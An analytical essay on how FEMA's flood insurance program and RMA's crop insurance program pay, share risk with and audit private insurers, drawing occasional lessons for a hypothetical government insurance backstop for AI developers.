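Suppose the Iowa company has two groups of policies, each with $1 million in premiums. It correctly expects claims of $800,000 from the first group and $1.2 million from the second. If it puts both in the Commercial Fund, the gain on the first group offsets the loss on the second, and neither the company nor the government gains or loses anything. If it moves the second group to the Assigned Risk Fund, it keeps $150,000 of the gain on the first group and bears only $3,000 of the loss on the second. After the quota share, the company gains $137,445 at the government's expense.

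An ordinary insurer that spots a bad risk might reduce the total loss by charging more, refusing cover or insisting on improvements. Moving a policy from one fund to the other doesn't reduce the total loss, because it doesn't change the premium or the cover, or require any improvements.

The industry replies that companies need to be able to cede risk because they have to insure everyone. Glauber reproduces a comparison from an industry report on profitability between other property insurers, which can turn customers away or adjust their rates, and crop insurers, which must take all eligible farmers "regardless of risk profile". A company that had to accept every underpriced policy and keep all of the losses might leave the state. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the Assigned Risk Fund as a way to extend the program to all eligible farmers. The Risk Management Agency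 said in 2010 that the fund's protective terms let companies keep serving the riskier areas.

This is a good argument for having something like the Assigned Risk Fund. The fund exists so that companies can pass on bad risks, and a company that uses it is following the rules. But the argument does not settle how large the company's interest in the fund should be. RMA also said that companies needed enough profit and risk in the fund to handle its claims properly, and a company that loses at most $420 on a $10,000 mistake has little financial reason to do so. The duty to insure everyone also does not explain why companies should keep 97.5% of the first band of gains in most states while bearing 42.5% of the first band of losses. RMA set those terms to attract companies to places they had neglected.

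A government designing a backstop for AI developers would face the same trade-off. If it required insurers to cover every developer at a set price, they would want a way to cede the developers they considered dangerous, and those developers might never be affected by that judgment. If insurers could set their own prices and refuse cover, they would have less need to cede, and a careless developer would have to pay more or improve its practices to get insurance. But some developers might then have no insurance.

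## How the government sets the insurers' pay

A WYO company bears none of the flood losses, so its profit must come from what FEMA pays it for its work. A crop insurer can earn money from the government's subsidy for its expenses and also from underwriting gains, which it makes in most years because the premiums it keeps exceed its share of the claims. FEMA and RMA both pay for expenses mainly as a percentage of premiums, rather than starting from what the work costs each company.

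### What a flood insurer receives

Under Article IV of FEMA's Arrangement, a WYO company keeps 15% of each premium for insurance agents' commissions and a second percentage for its other operating expenses, then puts the rest in the separate account for federal money. FEMA also pays fees for handling claims and can pay a bonus to companies that meet its marketing goals. Total bonuses can't exceed 2% of all WYO premiums.

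FEMA bases the operating percentage on the industry's expenses in five other lines of insurance. These are homeowners, farmowners, commercial property, fire and "allied lines", which cover perils such as wind and hail. FEMA adds up insurers' general expenses, taxes and selling costs other than commissions on these lines, and divides the total by their premiums. If insurers collected $100 billion in premiums on the five lines and spent $15 billion on these items, every WYO company could keep 15% of its flood premiums, whatever its own costs.

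The Arrangement gives this method but not the resulting percentage. FEMA's explanation of the formula in the Federal Register (2019) implies about 15% for fiscal year 2019, or 30% with commissions. The example below uses that rate and takes the claims department's fee from the fiscal 2016 rates that GAO published.

| Payment on a $1,000 policy | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' commissions | 15% of premium | $150 |
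| Operating expenses | About 15% of premium | $150 |
| Claims department, fixed part | 0.9% of premium | $9 |
| Bonus | At most 2% of premium, averaged over all companies | $0 to $20 |
| Total if there is no claim | | $309 to $329 |

The company pays its agents, staff, vendor and state premium taxes out of this money and keeps the rest. Homeowners bear the cost, because FEMA takes the companies' pay into account when it sets premium rates.

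If the house floods with a $100,000 loss, FEMA would pay the company another $1,500 for its claims department, or 1.5% of the loss, at the 2016 rates. FEMA would also pay the adjuster's fee. For claims above $50,000, that fee was a percentage of the loss, starting at 3.4% and falling for larger claims. Nearly all the companies GAO reviewed said they passed the whole fee on to the adjuster.

Both fees rise with the size of the claim. If the adjuster overestimated the damage by $10,000, as in the earlier example, the company would receive an extra $150 at these rates and the adjuster would receive up to $340 more. These amounts are probably too small to tempt anyone to inflate a claim. Still, a company that pays for a second inspection to catch the mistake would lose the $150 as well as the cost of the inspection.

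### Flat allowances and actual costs

A flat allowance gives a company a reason to work efficiently, because it keeps whatever it saves. It can automate paperwork or negotiate a lower price with its vendor. But it can also save money by training claims staff less or giving them less time for each file, and FEMA would pay it the same amount.

FEMA instead reimburses companies for the actual cost of engineers, lawyers and other experts. A company then has no reason to avoid hiring an engineer when a claim needs one, but little reason to look for a cheaper one. FEMA has had to control these costs by checking requests itself. In March 2015 it ended a rule that had let companies spend up to $2,500 on an expert without its approval, and in July 2016 it removed a similar $5,000 threshold for litigation.

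The direct servicing agent is paid in a third way. GAO reported in 2016 that this contractor had won a mostly fixed-price contract through competitive bidding and charged a flat price for each type of policy, regardless of the premium. A flat price probably matches the work better than a share of the premium does. A policy with a $3,000 premium takes about as much work to issue as one with a $1,000 premium, but a WYO company keeps three times as much for the first.

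### Where the flood rates came from

FEMA set the commission allowance at 15% in 1983, after consulting the industry, and has not changed it since. In 2001 it raised the operating allowance by one percentage point because some companies said the existing rate did not cover their costs, but it did not first check their actual expenses. The extra point cost about $25 million in fiscal year 2007, and GAO found that the six companies it examined would have made money on their operating allowance without the extra point.

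GAO recommended in 2009 that FEMA reassess the extra point immediately. GAO later reported that FEMA wanted more time to collect reliable data. FEMA did not drop the extra point until fiscal year 2019.

The government was quicker to change the fees for handling claims. Before 2008 it paid companies 3.3% of the value of claims, so these fees rose sharply after a major hurricane. Total payments to WYO companies peaked at more than $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2006, or about 67% of the premiums they collected, largely because of the 2005 hurricanes. Claims departments do have more work after a hurricane, but the fee doubled when a claim was twice as large, and a $200,000 claim does not usually take twice as much office work as a $100,000 claim.

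FEMA concluded that it had significantly overpaid companies after Hurricane Katrina. In 2008 it collected cost data from some of them and changed the fee to 1.5% of claims plus 1% of premiums (later 0.9%). Under the old terms, a $100,000 claim would have earned the company $3,300 instead of $1,500. GAO found that this was the only time FEMA had used actual flood expenses to change its rates. The change shows that FEMA could use actual expenses without perfect data from every company.

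### How much profit flood insurers make

Because WYO companies share no risk, FEMA does not pay them an explicit profit. Their profit is the difference between their allowances and their costs, and FEMA has never reliably measured it.

In 2009 GAO tried to measure how much FEMA's payments exceeded insurers' expenses, using six companies that together wrote 53% of WYO premiums. It compared the payments for 2005 through 2007 with the flood expenses the companies had reported to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which collects insurers' accounts for state regulators. FEMA had paid the companies $327.1 million more than their reported expenses, which was 16.5% of the payments, or about 20% of the expenses.

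Those three years may not have been typical, since they included Katrina and the old claims fee. The data also had flaws. Some companies had subtracted FEMA's payments from their expenses before reporting them, so GAO had to get more information from company officials. Another company's expenses included payments to an affiliate that may have included some profit.

GAO found larger problems when it examined ten companies' results for 2014. Based on the expenses they had reported, their profit was 25% of what FEMA paid them, but eight of the ten had left out some expenses. Four had not counted legal, engineering and similar costs that FEMA reimburses, partly because some considered these FEMA's expenses. Another had left out the fees it paid its vendor for handling claims. When GAO corrected the figures, the profit fell to 15%.

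| Ten companies in 2014 | FEMA paid | Corrected expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commissions | $332.0 million | $403.9 million | −$71.9 million |
| Operating expenses, including bonuses | $403.0 million | $218.1 million | +$184.9 million |
| Claims handling | $62.4 million | $56.7 million | +$5.7 million |
| Other | $0 | $0.7 million | −$0.7 million |
| Total | $797.4 million | $679.4 million | +$118.0 million |

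The 15% is an average of results that ranged from about 2% to 38%, and GAO warned against treating it as a guide to other years. The corrected figure also leaves out any profit that affiliated vendors made, so the true margin remains unknown, although 15% is a better estimate than 25%.

The table shows that the allowance based on other property insurance was nearly twice what these companies spent on operations, while the 15% for commissions was too low. Some companies told GAO that they paid agents more than 15% because of stiff competition for business. FEMA sets the premium, so the companies could not compete on price and instead competed for the agents who bring in customers. In effect, they used part of their surplus from the operations allowance to pay higher commissions.

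Hardly any of the profit in 2014 came from handling claims, though claims were low that year, at about 19% of premiums. The obvious ways for a company to earn more were to sell more insurance or spend less on running the business, and neither depends on how accurately it settles claims.

### The unfinished reform of flood pay

GAO recommended in 2009 that FEMA decide in advance how much of its payment rates should cover expenses and how much should be profit, then compare those amounts with the companies' results every year. FEMA accepted most of GAO's other recommendations but disagreed with those on the transparency of payments.

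In the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012, Congress required FEMA to develop a new method of setting the companies' pay, based on actual flood expenses, and to issue a rule. FEMA could get the data from the companies, from NAIC or from both. The payments had to track companies' actual expenses "as closely as practicably possible", and the rule had to cover both catastrophic and ordinary years. FEMA had until January 2013 to develop the method and until July 2013 to issue the rule.

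FEMA missed both deadlines. It began work on a rule in late 2014, but progress slowed as it moved staff to lawsuits over claims from Hurricane Sandy. In September 2016 it still could not say when it would finish. Its officials thought companies with about 80% of WYO premiums were by then reporting usable data on selling and operating costs. Those costs averaged about 25% of premiums, while FEMA was paying the companies 30.9%.

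In July 2019 FEMA published an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask for comments before it proposes a rule. IA Magazine's *FEMA Examines WYO Carrier Compensation* (2019), written for insurance agents, explains that the notice outlined three possible methods for paying insurers, all using actual flood expenses. In the notice, FEMA defended its existing method by saying that flood expense data had only recently become widely available and were still limited in reliability. However, companies had been reporting flood expenses to NAIC since 1997.

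GAO has tracked what happened after the comment period:

- By February 2021 FEMA had finished reviewing the comments and decided to rethink its approach.
- By January 2022 it had hired a contractor to study the quality of the expense data and suggest ways to use it.
- In September 2023 it completed its internal review of the study.
- By March 2024 it had set up groups of specialists to work out the details of a new method.
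- By July 2025 it had suspended important parts of their work, including their research into companies' costs and profits.

The contract for fiscal year 2027 still relies on the five other lines of insurance, more than 13 years after the deadline for the new rule.

The delay is partly understandable, because paying actual costs is difficult. A company that gets back whatever it spends has little reason to control its spending, and one with an affiliated vendor could increase its reported costs by paying the affiliate more. Costs also vary widely between companies, so a single rate based on average costs would overpay some and underpay others. GAO recommended in 2016 that FEMA take such differences into account, and FEMA agreed.

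But these difficulties don't explain why FEMA has not at least published a yearly comparison of payments and costs. GAO has pointed out that FEMA could do that under its existing formula.

### The crop insurers' expense subsidy

RMA pays crop insurers an administrative and operating (A&O) subsidy for selling and servicing policies. Taxpayers fund this subsidy on top of the premium, whereas the flood allowance comes out of the customer's premium. The subsidy covers staff, agents' commissions and the adjusters who verify claims, so a crop insurer that sends out a second adjuster receives no separate fee for the visit. The visit may still be worthwhile because the insurer bears a share of the losses.

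GAO found that the subsidy averaged $1.6 billion a year from 2011 through 2022, and that the companies' underwriting gains averaged $1.4 billion. Together they made up about a third of the program's cost to the government. In 2022 the subsidy reached $2.2 billion and the gains $1.5 billion.

RMA calculates the subsidy as a percentage of the premium, and the percentage depends on the type of policy. When crop prices rise, the crop in the same field is worth more, so the premium goes up. Suppose a farmer's premium rises from $10,000 to $15,000 because the price of corn has risen by half. At a subsidy rate of 12%, the company's subsidy would rise from $1,200 to $1,800 for the same work.

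The SRA limits this effect by capping the subsidy for most types of policy, at $1.3 billion for all companies together in 2022. If the subsidies for these policies add up to more than the cap, RMA cuts them all in proportion. For example, if the total were already at the cap and every premium rose by half, RMA would have to cut the 12% rate to 8%, and the company would still receive $1,200.

The cap does not apply to livestock policies or to area policies, which pay out according to the results of a whole area, such as a county, instead of a single farm. These policies have grown in number and size, and help explain why the total subsidy in 2022 was about $900 million above the cap. They made up 97 of the 100 policies with the largest subsidies. The companies received more than $3 million for each of two policies, one for dairy and one for grazing land.

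At the other extreme, the 10,000 policies with the smallest subsidies brought in a total of about $75,000, or $7.50 each, which can pay for very little of an agent's time. Nearly half of all policies had subsidies of $500 or less, and together they accounted for only 6% of the money. A farmers' organization told GAO that this gives companies an incentive to concentrate on large farms and neglect small ones. The companies must still insure small farms, but the subsidy doesn't encourage them to do it well.

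### The industry's case for a larger subsidy

A crop insurance trade association told GAO that the capped subsidy does not cover the companies' actual expenses. It wanted to keep the fixed percentage and said a larger total would let companies reward agents for serving smaller farms.

Some evidence supports the first claim. The companies reported expenses above their subsidies in both 2020 and 2021, and Glauber's 2016 study found that this had been true since the mid-1990s. The cap also seems to have lowered the subsidy relative to premiums, from an average of about 13% from 2011 through 2017 to about 11% in 2022, even though uncapped policies had grown.

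However, reported expenses are a poor measure of what the work has to cost. RMA does not require companies to have these reports audited. More importantly, the companies spent over 90% of their subsidies on commissions in both years. RMA sets the premium, so a company that wants to grow has to attract agents from its competitors by paying them more. Glauber pointed out that commissions tend to be highest in the states where underwriting gains are largest. This suggests that commissions don't simply reflect the work of selling a policy.

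So part of the shortfall probably results from high profits rather than low pay. If RMA raised the subsidy, companies might spend much of the increase on bidding for the same agents. The SRA limits this by allowing a company to spend no more than 80% of its subsidy in each state on basic commissions, or up to 100% including profit sharing if it meets certain conditions.

The share of the subsidy that goes to agents also affects how carefully companies can work. If agents get more than 90% of it, less than 10% is left for adjusters, claims staff and everything else, so companies have to pay for much of their claims work out of underwriting gains.

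Congress has since sided with the industry on the subsidy. The 2025 budget law, Public Law 119-21, added a yearly adjustment for inflation and a minimum rate of 17% of premium for specialty crops such as fruit and vegetables. It also gave companies an extra 6% of premium on many policies in states where claims exceed 120% of premiums, to help pay for adjusting claims. The extra 6% at least goes to states where companies have more claims to check, but it is still a percentage of premium.

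### Whether crop insurers earn too much

Crop insurers risk their own capital, so they need to earn a return on it. In 2023, GAO tried to work out whether that return is higher than investors would require for similar risks.

It first calculated the companies' return for each year by dividing their underwriting gain or loss by the premiums they had kept. The return averaged 16.8% a year from 2011 through 2022, and ranged from a 15.3% loss in the 2012 drought to a 34.6% gain in 2016.

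GAO then estimated a market rate of return for property and casualty insurers, using the method of a 2009 study that the consulting firm Milliman did for the Department of Agriculture. The method averages the estimates from two standard models. The capital asset pricing model starts with the interest rate on safe government bonds and adds a premium based on how closely insurers' share prices follow the stock market. The discounted cash flow model derives the return from share prices and expected payments to shareholders. For 2003 through 2022, the first gave 10.3% and the second 10.1%, so GAO used 10.2%.

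| Rate of return | Percent a year |
|---|---|
| Crop insurers' average, 2011–2022 (GAO) | 16.8% |
| Crop insurers' total gains divided by total retained premiums, 2011–2022 | 15.7% |
| RMA's target in the 2011 agreement | 14.5% |
| Market rate, 2003–2022 (GAO) | 10.2% |

The second figure is lower because GAO's average weights every year equally, while premiums were much larger in 2022, when the return was only about 10%. GAO's average may also contain a small mistake, because GAO lists a 22.1% return for 2020 but its dollar figures for that year give 15.7%. Using that return would lower the 12-year average to about 16.3%. All three figures are well above the market rate.

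A more serious problem is that GAO compares crop insurers' return on premiums with a market return on equity, the money that shareholders have in the company. RMA uses premiums because crop insurers' equity figures are not publicly available. If equity is smaller than retained premiums, GAO's comparison understates the companies' return. RMA found that retained premiums averaged 115% of equity from 2001 through 2008. At that ratio, a 16.8% return on premiums would be about 19% on equity.

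GAO's 16.8% return does not subtract the companies' unreimbursed expenses, and doing so would lower it. To bring the return down to 10.2%, those expenses would have had to average about $600 million a year. Total expenses would then have exceeded the subsidy by more than a third, though part of the excess would be commissions that companies pay to win business from each other.

GAO also compared combined ratios, which are claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. Crop insurers averaged 97.0, against 100.4 for the property and casualty industry, so they were more profitable by this measure too. Their profits varied more from year to year, which could justify a somewhat higher return. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in a 2017 study that GAO quotes, more cautiously saw "some evidence" of higher profits. It thought no single data problem was likely to explain the gap, but several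 together conceivably could.

Companies seem to find the business attractive. A reinsurer that bought a crop insurer in 2016 cited the low capital requirements as a benefit, and a fourteenth company joined the federal crop insurance program in 2023. GAO's figures on earnings end in 2022. In May 2023, CBO projected that from 2024 through 2033, underwriting gains would average $1.8 billion a year and administrative and operating (A&O) subsidies $2.0 billion. That projection predates the 2025 law that increased the subsidies.

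### The clause that blocks savings

GAO estimated that the government could save about $720 million a year from 2024 through 2033 if companies earned the market rate, or $251 million a year if they earned RMA's 14.5% target. Reducing the companies' share of premiums from 79% to 74% would save about $116 million a year, even if they still earned 16.8% on what they kept.

The trade association replied that lower returns could lead companies to stop selling in some states. This concern is reasonable because some states are much less profitable than others. But a farmers' organization and a public policy institute told GAO that the program would still be profitable enough for companies to stay, and GAO also concluded that the market rate would be enough for them to take part. A cut aimed at the most profitable states would be less likely to drive companies out than a uniform one.

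In practice, RMA can't test who is right. The 2014 farm bill, one of the large laws Congress passes periodically to renew agricultural programs, requires any renegotiation of the SRA to be budget neutral. A new agreement can't reduce the companies' total expected underwriting gains or their total A&O subsidies. If RMA finds savings, it must return them to the companies through higher gains or subsidies.

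RMA can therefore move money between companies or states, but it can't save the taxpayer any. It also couldn't lower the insurers' pay when market returns fell. The Milliman study, which informed the 2010 negotiations, estimated a market rate of return of 12.8% for 1989 through 2008. For later periods, GAO estimated 11.0% in its 2017 review and 10.2% in 2023, while the target stayed at 14.5%.

In 2017 and 2023, GAO asked Congress to consider repealing the clause. A bill introduced in the 2017–2018 Congress would have allowed RMA to negotiate savings, but it did not pass.

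### Weaknesses of both pay systems

The percentage of premium that an insurer receives is a poor measure of its work or risk. FEMA paid WYO companies, which bear no risk, about 36% of premiums in 2014, while crop insurers, which bear some, received about 19% in 2022, including their underwriting gains. Much of the difference probably arises because the average crop policy has a premium of about $16,000, so even a small percentage pays for a lot of work.

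Premiums would be an equally poor guide to the cost of underwriting an AI developer. An insurer might need months to examine a small developer with an unusual and dangerous system, but much less time to examine a larger developer with a well-understood product. If the government based the insurer's pay only on premiums, the insurer would lose money by examining the small developer properly. A fixed price for each examination, like the direct servicing agent's price for each policy, would fit the work better, though it would not guarantee that the insurer did the work well.

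Both agencies also rely on borrowed or unaudited figures. FEMA uses the costs of other property insurance, and RMA's target return drew on a study of insurers in general. Cover for AI developers has no obvious equivalent of homeowners insurance from which the government could borrow a cost ratio. The government would do better to require, from the first contract, audited accounts of what the work costs. FEMA has found it very hard to get consistent data from companies that had already kept their accounts in different ways for decades.

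The two programs face different obstacles to changing the rates. FEMA writes a new contract every year and has a legal duty to change its formula, but has not finished doing so. RMA has a method for estimating a fair return, but the law stops it from using the result to save money. A contract for AI cover could avoid both problems if its pay rates expired on a fixed date and the agency had to publish the insurers' costs and profits before setting new ones.

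## How the government audits the insurers

FEMA and RMA check the insurers' records and recheck some of their work. These checks matter most in flood insurance, where the insurers have no capital at risk.

A reviewer can easily see from a claim file whether it contains the right forms, whether the company paid on time and whether the figures add up. It is much harder to tell how carefully the adjuster examined the house, or whether a more skeptical adjuster would have recommended a smaller payment.

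### Admission, monthly data and financial audits

FEMA's *Write Your Own Program Financial Control Plan* (2026) sets out the checks on flood insurers. To join the program, a company must show that it can process flood policies and report its transactions correctly. It also needs experience in property and casualty insurance and a good record with state regulators. These conditions can keep out a novice or a company in trouble, but they are little guide to how a company will handle flood claims.

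Once admitted, the company sends its transactions every day to FEMA's computer system, Pivot, which rejects entries that break the program's rules. Each month it must reconcile these transactions with its financial reports and certify the reports under penalty of perjury. It must explain any differences and keep them within limits, such as $50,000 for claims paid. FEMA sends warnings after four, six and nine months in a row above a limit. These checks can catch a missing payment or a duplicate policy, but not an inflated claim if the company records the same inflated amount everywhere.

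Every two years, an independent accounting firm audits each insurer's flood accounts and examines samples of its policy and claim files. The insurer chooses the firm and pays for the audit, which could make the firm reluctant to criticize it. FEMA reduces this risk by supplying the sample files and requiring the firm to follow government auditing standards.

### Reviews of policies and claims

FEMA also reviews each company's underwriting every year and its claims at least twice a year. In a claims review, it counts a minor problem as one error and a major problem as three. It divides the total by twelve times the number of files, and a score of 10% or more is unsatisfactory. The last column below follows from this formula, assuming one major problem per file and no minor ones.

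| Claims closed, from floods in the past six months | Minimum number of files reviewed | Files that could have a major problem without the company failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 3 | 1 |
| 50–249 | 5 | 1 |
| 250–999 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000–2,499 | 20 | 7 |
| 2,500–9,999 | 25 | 9 |
| 10,000 or more | 35 | 13 |

A large company could therefore pass with major problems in more than a third of the files, which makes the rating a lenient test of quality. The company would still have to correct those problems.

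The underwriting review is stricter. A company fails if more than 10% of the new policies reviewed have critical errors, such as a mistake that changes the premium. But the samples are small, with a minimum of five files for a company that wrote between 51 and 1,000 new policies in the review period and 25 for one that wrote more than 2,500. If FEMA rated companies on five files alone, a company with critical errors in 5% of its files would fail 23% of the time, and one with critical errors in 20% would pass 33% of the time.

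Both reviews depend mainly on the company's own files. If an insurance agent enters the wrong foundation type and every document repeats it, the file will look correct. FEMA can also compare a random sample of policies with public information about the buildings, which gives it a better chance of noticing the error.

FEMA reviews insurers' customer service every three years. A company gets a satisfactory rating if it submits a complete report on its calls, messages and complaints and supplies whatever else FEMA requests, regardless of how well it treated its customers.

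### Reinspections, repayment and sanctions

After a major flood, FEMA may reinspect a random sample of claims. It picks at least 15 from a company with 400 to 1,999 claims from the flood, and at least 45 from a company with 5,000 or more. An inspector normally visits the house with the homeowner and a representative of the company, though FEMA may review only the documents if it picked fewer than ten of the company's claims. FEMA can also reinspect a claim after an appeal or a government inquiry.

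An inspector can best check an adjuster's judgment by visiting the house and comparing it with the estimate. But visits start at least 30 days after FEMA requests the files, and by then the homeowner may have thrown away evidence such as ruined kitchen cabinets.

If FEMA or the company discovers an overpayment, the company must repay it, and it can't use NFIP money to do so. The $10,000 overpayment in the earlier example therefore costs the company nothing when it pays the claim, but may cost it $10,000 later.

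But FEMA is unlikely to find the mistake. Suppose the company has closed 1,000 claims and FEMA reviews the minimum of 20. There is a 2% chance that FEMA picks this file, so the expected cost of the mistake is $200, even if the reviewer would be certain to spot it. Adding a reinspection sample of 15 raises the expected cost to about $350, still less than the $500 second inspection. A company with only 50 claims has a stronger incentive to pay for the second inspection, because FEMA would review at least five of them. The rule also discourages companies from looking for their own mistakes after paying a claim, since they must report and repay any overpayment they find.

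FEMA can order an extra assessment "for cause" if a company's claim payments differ greatly from the program's average, or if it receives many complaints. Comparing payments with the average can expose a habit of overpaying that would be hard to see in any one claim file. But a company's payments may also be higher because the houses it insures flooded more deeply.

FEMA can cancel a company's contract after an unsatisfactory review, or it can instead require more staff training, closer supervision or a plan to correct the problems. The listed consequences do not include fines, which leaves a wide gap between these mild measures and cancellation. FEMA would probably hesitate to cancel a large company's contract, because it would have to find someone else to service all of that company's policies.

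### How consistently FEMA has used its checks

In 2009 GAO examined FEMA's oversight of ten companies that together wrote more than half of flood premiums. FEMA had collected nearly all the monthly data, reinspected claims as its plan required, and completed most of the biennial audits and the underwriting and claims reviews. It had rarely or never used the plan's other checks, including audits for cause and reviews of marketing, litigation and customer service.

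Officials said they had concentrated on underwriting and claims because these most affected whether payments were correct. That was sensible. A more serious problem was that FEMA staff and a contractor kept the results in different places, with no central record, so it would have been hard to notice when one company was doing badly on several checks at once. An audit for cause would be most useful in such a case.

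According to GAO, FEMA then built a system to track the main audits, reviews and reinspections, and assigned someone outside the monitoring process to look at the results. FEMA also formally dropped several checks. It ended marketing reviews because it had tied the companies' bonuses to its own growth targets, and it replaced customer service reviews with a liaison to state insurance regulators. It told GAO it was covering litigation in other ways.

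FEMA later brought these reviews back. It told the companies that it was delaying some of the reviews in its December 2020 plan by a year, to fiscal year 2023 (Huang, 2021, *Clarification to the Write Your Own Program Financial Control Plan*). The 2026 plan requires reviews of marketing, customer service and litigation.

A 2016 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), *FEMA Does Not Provide Adequate Oversight of Its National Flood Insurance*, found no evidence that FEMA was using its reviews to improve the program. FEMA had asked for the audit, and its managers acknowledged that they had no reliable way to identify systemic problems.

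The inspector general also examined 269 policies with extra claims expenses from October 2012 through December 2014, a period that included Hurricane Sandy. The vast majority of bills for experts such as engineers were just under $2,500, above which companies then needed FEMA's approval.

| What the inspector general checked | Problem | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 182 policies with expert expenses | Inadequate support, such as a flat fee with no record of hours | 91% |
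| 190 engineering reports | No signature, seal or date | 35% |
| 190 engineering reports | Engineer not licensed in the state | 6% |
| 139 policies that should have had extra adjuster fees reported | Fee missing or wrongly calculated | 52% |

These are mostly paperwork and arithmetic errors, and they do not prove that the experts overcharged. Neither do the bills just under $2,500, since a company might have wanted to avoid the delay of seeking approval. But those bills do suggest that companies adjust to a known threshold, so an overseer should also check some bills below it.

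Reviewing legal costs took more judgment. In one case the company's lawyers expected to spend $87,000 before trial, although the policy limit was $25,000. DHS OIG concluded that companies had little incentive to keep such costs reasonable. FEMA was supposed to assign one of its own lawyers to each case, but staff said it had too few.

### Dozens of companies and their shared vendors

The 2026 plan requires at least one underwriting review and two claims reviews of each company every year, a litigation review every two years, and marketing and customer service reviews every three years. For 48 companies, that comes to about 200 reviews a year. FEMA must also read the accounting firms' audits and follow up on the problems it finds.

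It is not clear how much FEMA's staff cuts in 2025 and 2026 have affected this work. The plan lets FEMA skip a round of underwriting reviews when it is busy with a disaster. If staff are short, the experience of 2009 suggests that FEMA would keep up the claims and underwriting reviews and let the others lapse. Reinspections after a large flood would probably suffer too, because they require people to travel to houses just when FEMA is busiest.

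Shared vendors make problems harder to recognize, because FEMA rates each company separately. Suppose eight companies use the same vendor, whose software causes a mistake in 5% of claims, and FEMA reviews five files from each company. It would find about two mistakes in the 40 files, probably at different companies, and each would look like an isolated slip. If FEMA grouped the results by vendor, it would have a better chance of spotting the common cause.

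In 2009 GAO considered having FEMA contract directly with several vendors while keeping the insurers' sales network. FEMA would then have far fewer firms to oversee. Vendors were more open to the idea than insurers, most of which told GAO they did not want to become federal contractors.

### How RMA relies on crop insurers' own reviews

RMA leaves much of the checking to the crop insurers. The Standard Reinsurance Agreement requires each company to have a quality control system and to review certain claims, including those on every policy that pays $200,000 or more. RMA sends the company a list of these policies, and the company must report the result of each review within 20 days of finishing it.

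This system worked badly at first. In 2005 GAO examined 120 claim files. The companies should have reviewed 80 of them, often because the claim exceeded the $100,000 threshold of the time, but had reviewed only 59. Most of these reviews were little more than arithmetic checks, and RMA had not examined their quality.

Completion rates have since improved. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found in *Assessment of Risk Management Agency's Oversight of High-Dollar Indemnities* (USDA OIG 2025) that companies had submitted reports for all but 148 (1.7%) of the 8,698 large policies they had to review for 2022. Those 148 policies accounted for $61.9 million in payments. RMA had no procedure for comparing its list of required reviews with the reports it received, but has since said it will do so every year.

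When RMA followed up, it found errors in six of the 148 policies, and the companies corrected $207,341 in claim payments and $78,657 in premiums. The inspector general still counted the whole $61.9 million as unsupported, because nobody had shown at the time that the payments were right. The $61.9 million measures how much RMA had left unchecked, so RMA's figures are a better guide to the money lost.

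The bigger weakness is that RMA rarely tests whether the reviews are any good. Until 2019 it examined claims above $500,000 itself, before the company paid them. It ended this because of the time and staff it took, and the replacement program has not focused on large individual claims. Every three years RMA assesses each company's controls, which includes checking ten of its large-claim reviews. One company had 1,623 policies subject to these reviews in 2022, so RMA would check fewer than 1% of its reviews for that year. RMA draws the ten from reviews the company has completed, so it can't use the sample to find reviews the company never did.

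Poor records can leave a much larger amount in doubt. Crop insurance includes "prevented planting" cover, which pays farmers who can't plant, for example because their fields are waterlogged. USDA OIG (2025) found that over $1 billion of these payments in North and South Dakota for 2020 were not fully supported, because the companies had no documents showing which acres were eligible. Many of the payments may have been correct, but the companies did not keep the evidence to show it, even though they had capital at risk.

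### Searching for unusual claims

RMA also looks for suspicious patterns in its data, as a law passed in 2000 requires. It pays the Center for Agribusiness Excellence, at Tarleton State University in Texas, to find farmers whose losses are unusual compared with those of similar farms nearby. The 2016 list had more than 2,000 farmers. Each receives a notice, and an inspector visits during the growing season and again before the harvest.

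At first, only the Farm Service Agency, another part of the Department of Agriculture, made these visits. From 2001 through 2004 it completed 64% of the inspections RMA requested, according to GAO. Nine states carried out none in at least one of those years, and the agency's headquarters did not know until GAO pointed it out. Some local officials saw no point in the visits because they thought RMA and the insurers ignored the results.

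Inspection results could also reach insurers too late. In September 2003 an inspector in Ohio judged a farmer's soybeans to be average or better for the county. RMA suspected the farmer of underreporting the crop, but the insurer received the information only in November, when the soybeans had been harvested and could no longer be measured in the field.

Since 2012 the companies have inspected half of the policies on the list. USDA OIG's *RMA's Utilization of Contracted Data Mining Results*, a 2017 audit, compared their inspections with the Farm Service Agency's. In both 2015 and 2016, the agency referred more than 100 cases to RMA, over 5% of its inspections, because the crops did not look like those on other farms in the area. The companies found no fraud, waste or abuse.

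Company officials said this was because the visits deterred farmers from cheating, but the government's visits should deter them too, so deterrence can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the center assigned some farmers to the companies deliberately and the rest at random, and a referral is not proof of fraud. The companies also reported only whether they had "reviewed" or "corrected" a record, so they may have found problems that RMA never heard about.

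Even so, these results are a reason not to rely on insurers' capital at risk alone. Farmers with frequent losses are likely candidates for the Assigned Risk Fund, and GAO had already concluded in 2005 that this fund gives companies less incentive to challenge doubtful claims.

RMA credits the list with saving about $1.16 billion from 2001 through 2015, mainly because farmers on it claimed less the following year. RMA had not validated this figure when the inspector general reviewed it. The figure may include savings the list didn't cause, because farmers who have just had unusually bad losses tend to do better the next year even if nobody visits them (regression toward the mean). However, it leaves out any savings after the first year. The list probably deters some false claims, but the amount is uncertain.

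RMA must also identify insurance agents and adjusters with unusual claims. In 2016 it listed 97 agents and 41 adjusters. RMA sent the list to the companies without saying what to do with it, and USDA OIG found that their responses ranged from nothing to full reviews.

RMA was still finding problems in April 2025, when it finished checking six companies. It sampled listed policies for which it had received no results, and found that the companies had either not done the required reviews and inspections or done them for the wrong county, year or policy. Because RMA looked only at policies with missing results, the check does not show how often companies fail to inspect.

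Data mining works for crops because many farmers grow the same crop in the same weather. A government that insured AI developers would have only a few developers to compare, with very different products, and perhaps no large claims for years. It would therefore have to examine each insurer's work directly.

### Improper payments and penalties

The Department of Agriculture also estimates how much crop insurance money is paid in the wrong amount. *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC)* puts the improper payment rate at 3.3% for fiscal year 2025, above RMA's target of 3%.

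| Fiscal year | Overpayments | Underpayments | Improper payments as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $153 million | $15 million | 1.4% |
| 2022 | $289 million | $15 million | 2.6% |
| 2023 | $362 million | $8 million | 2.6% |
| 2024 | $574 million | $5 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 | $359 million | $397 million | 3.3% |

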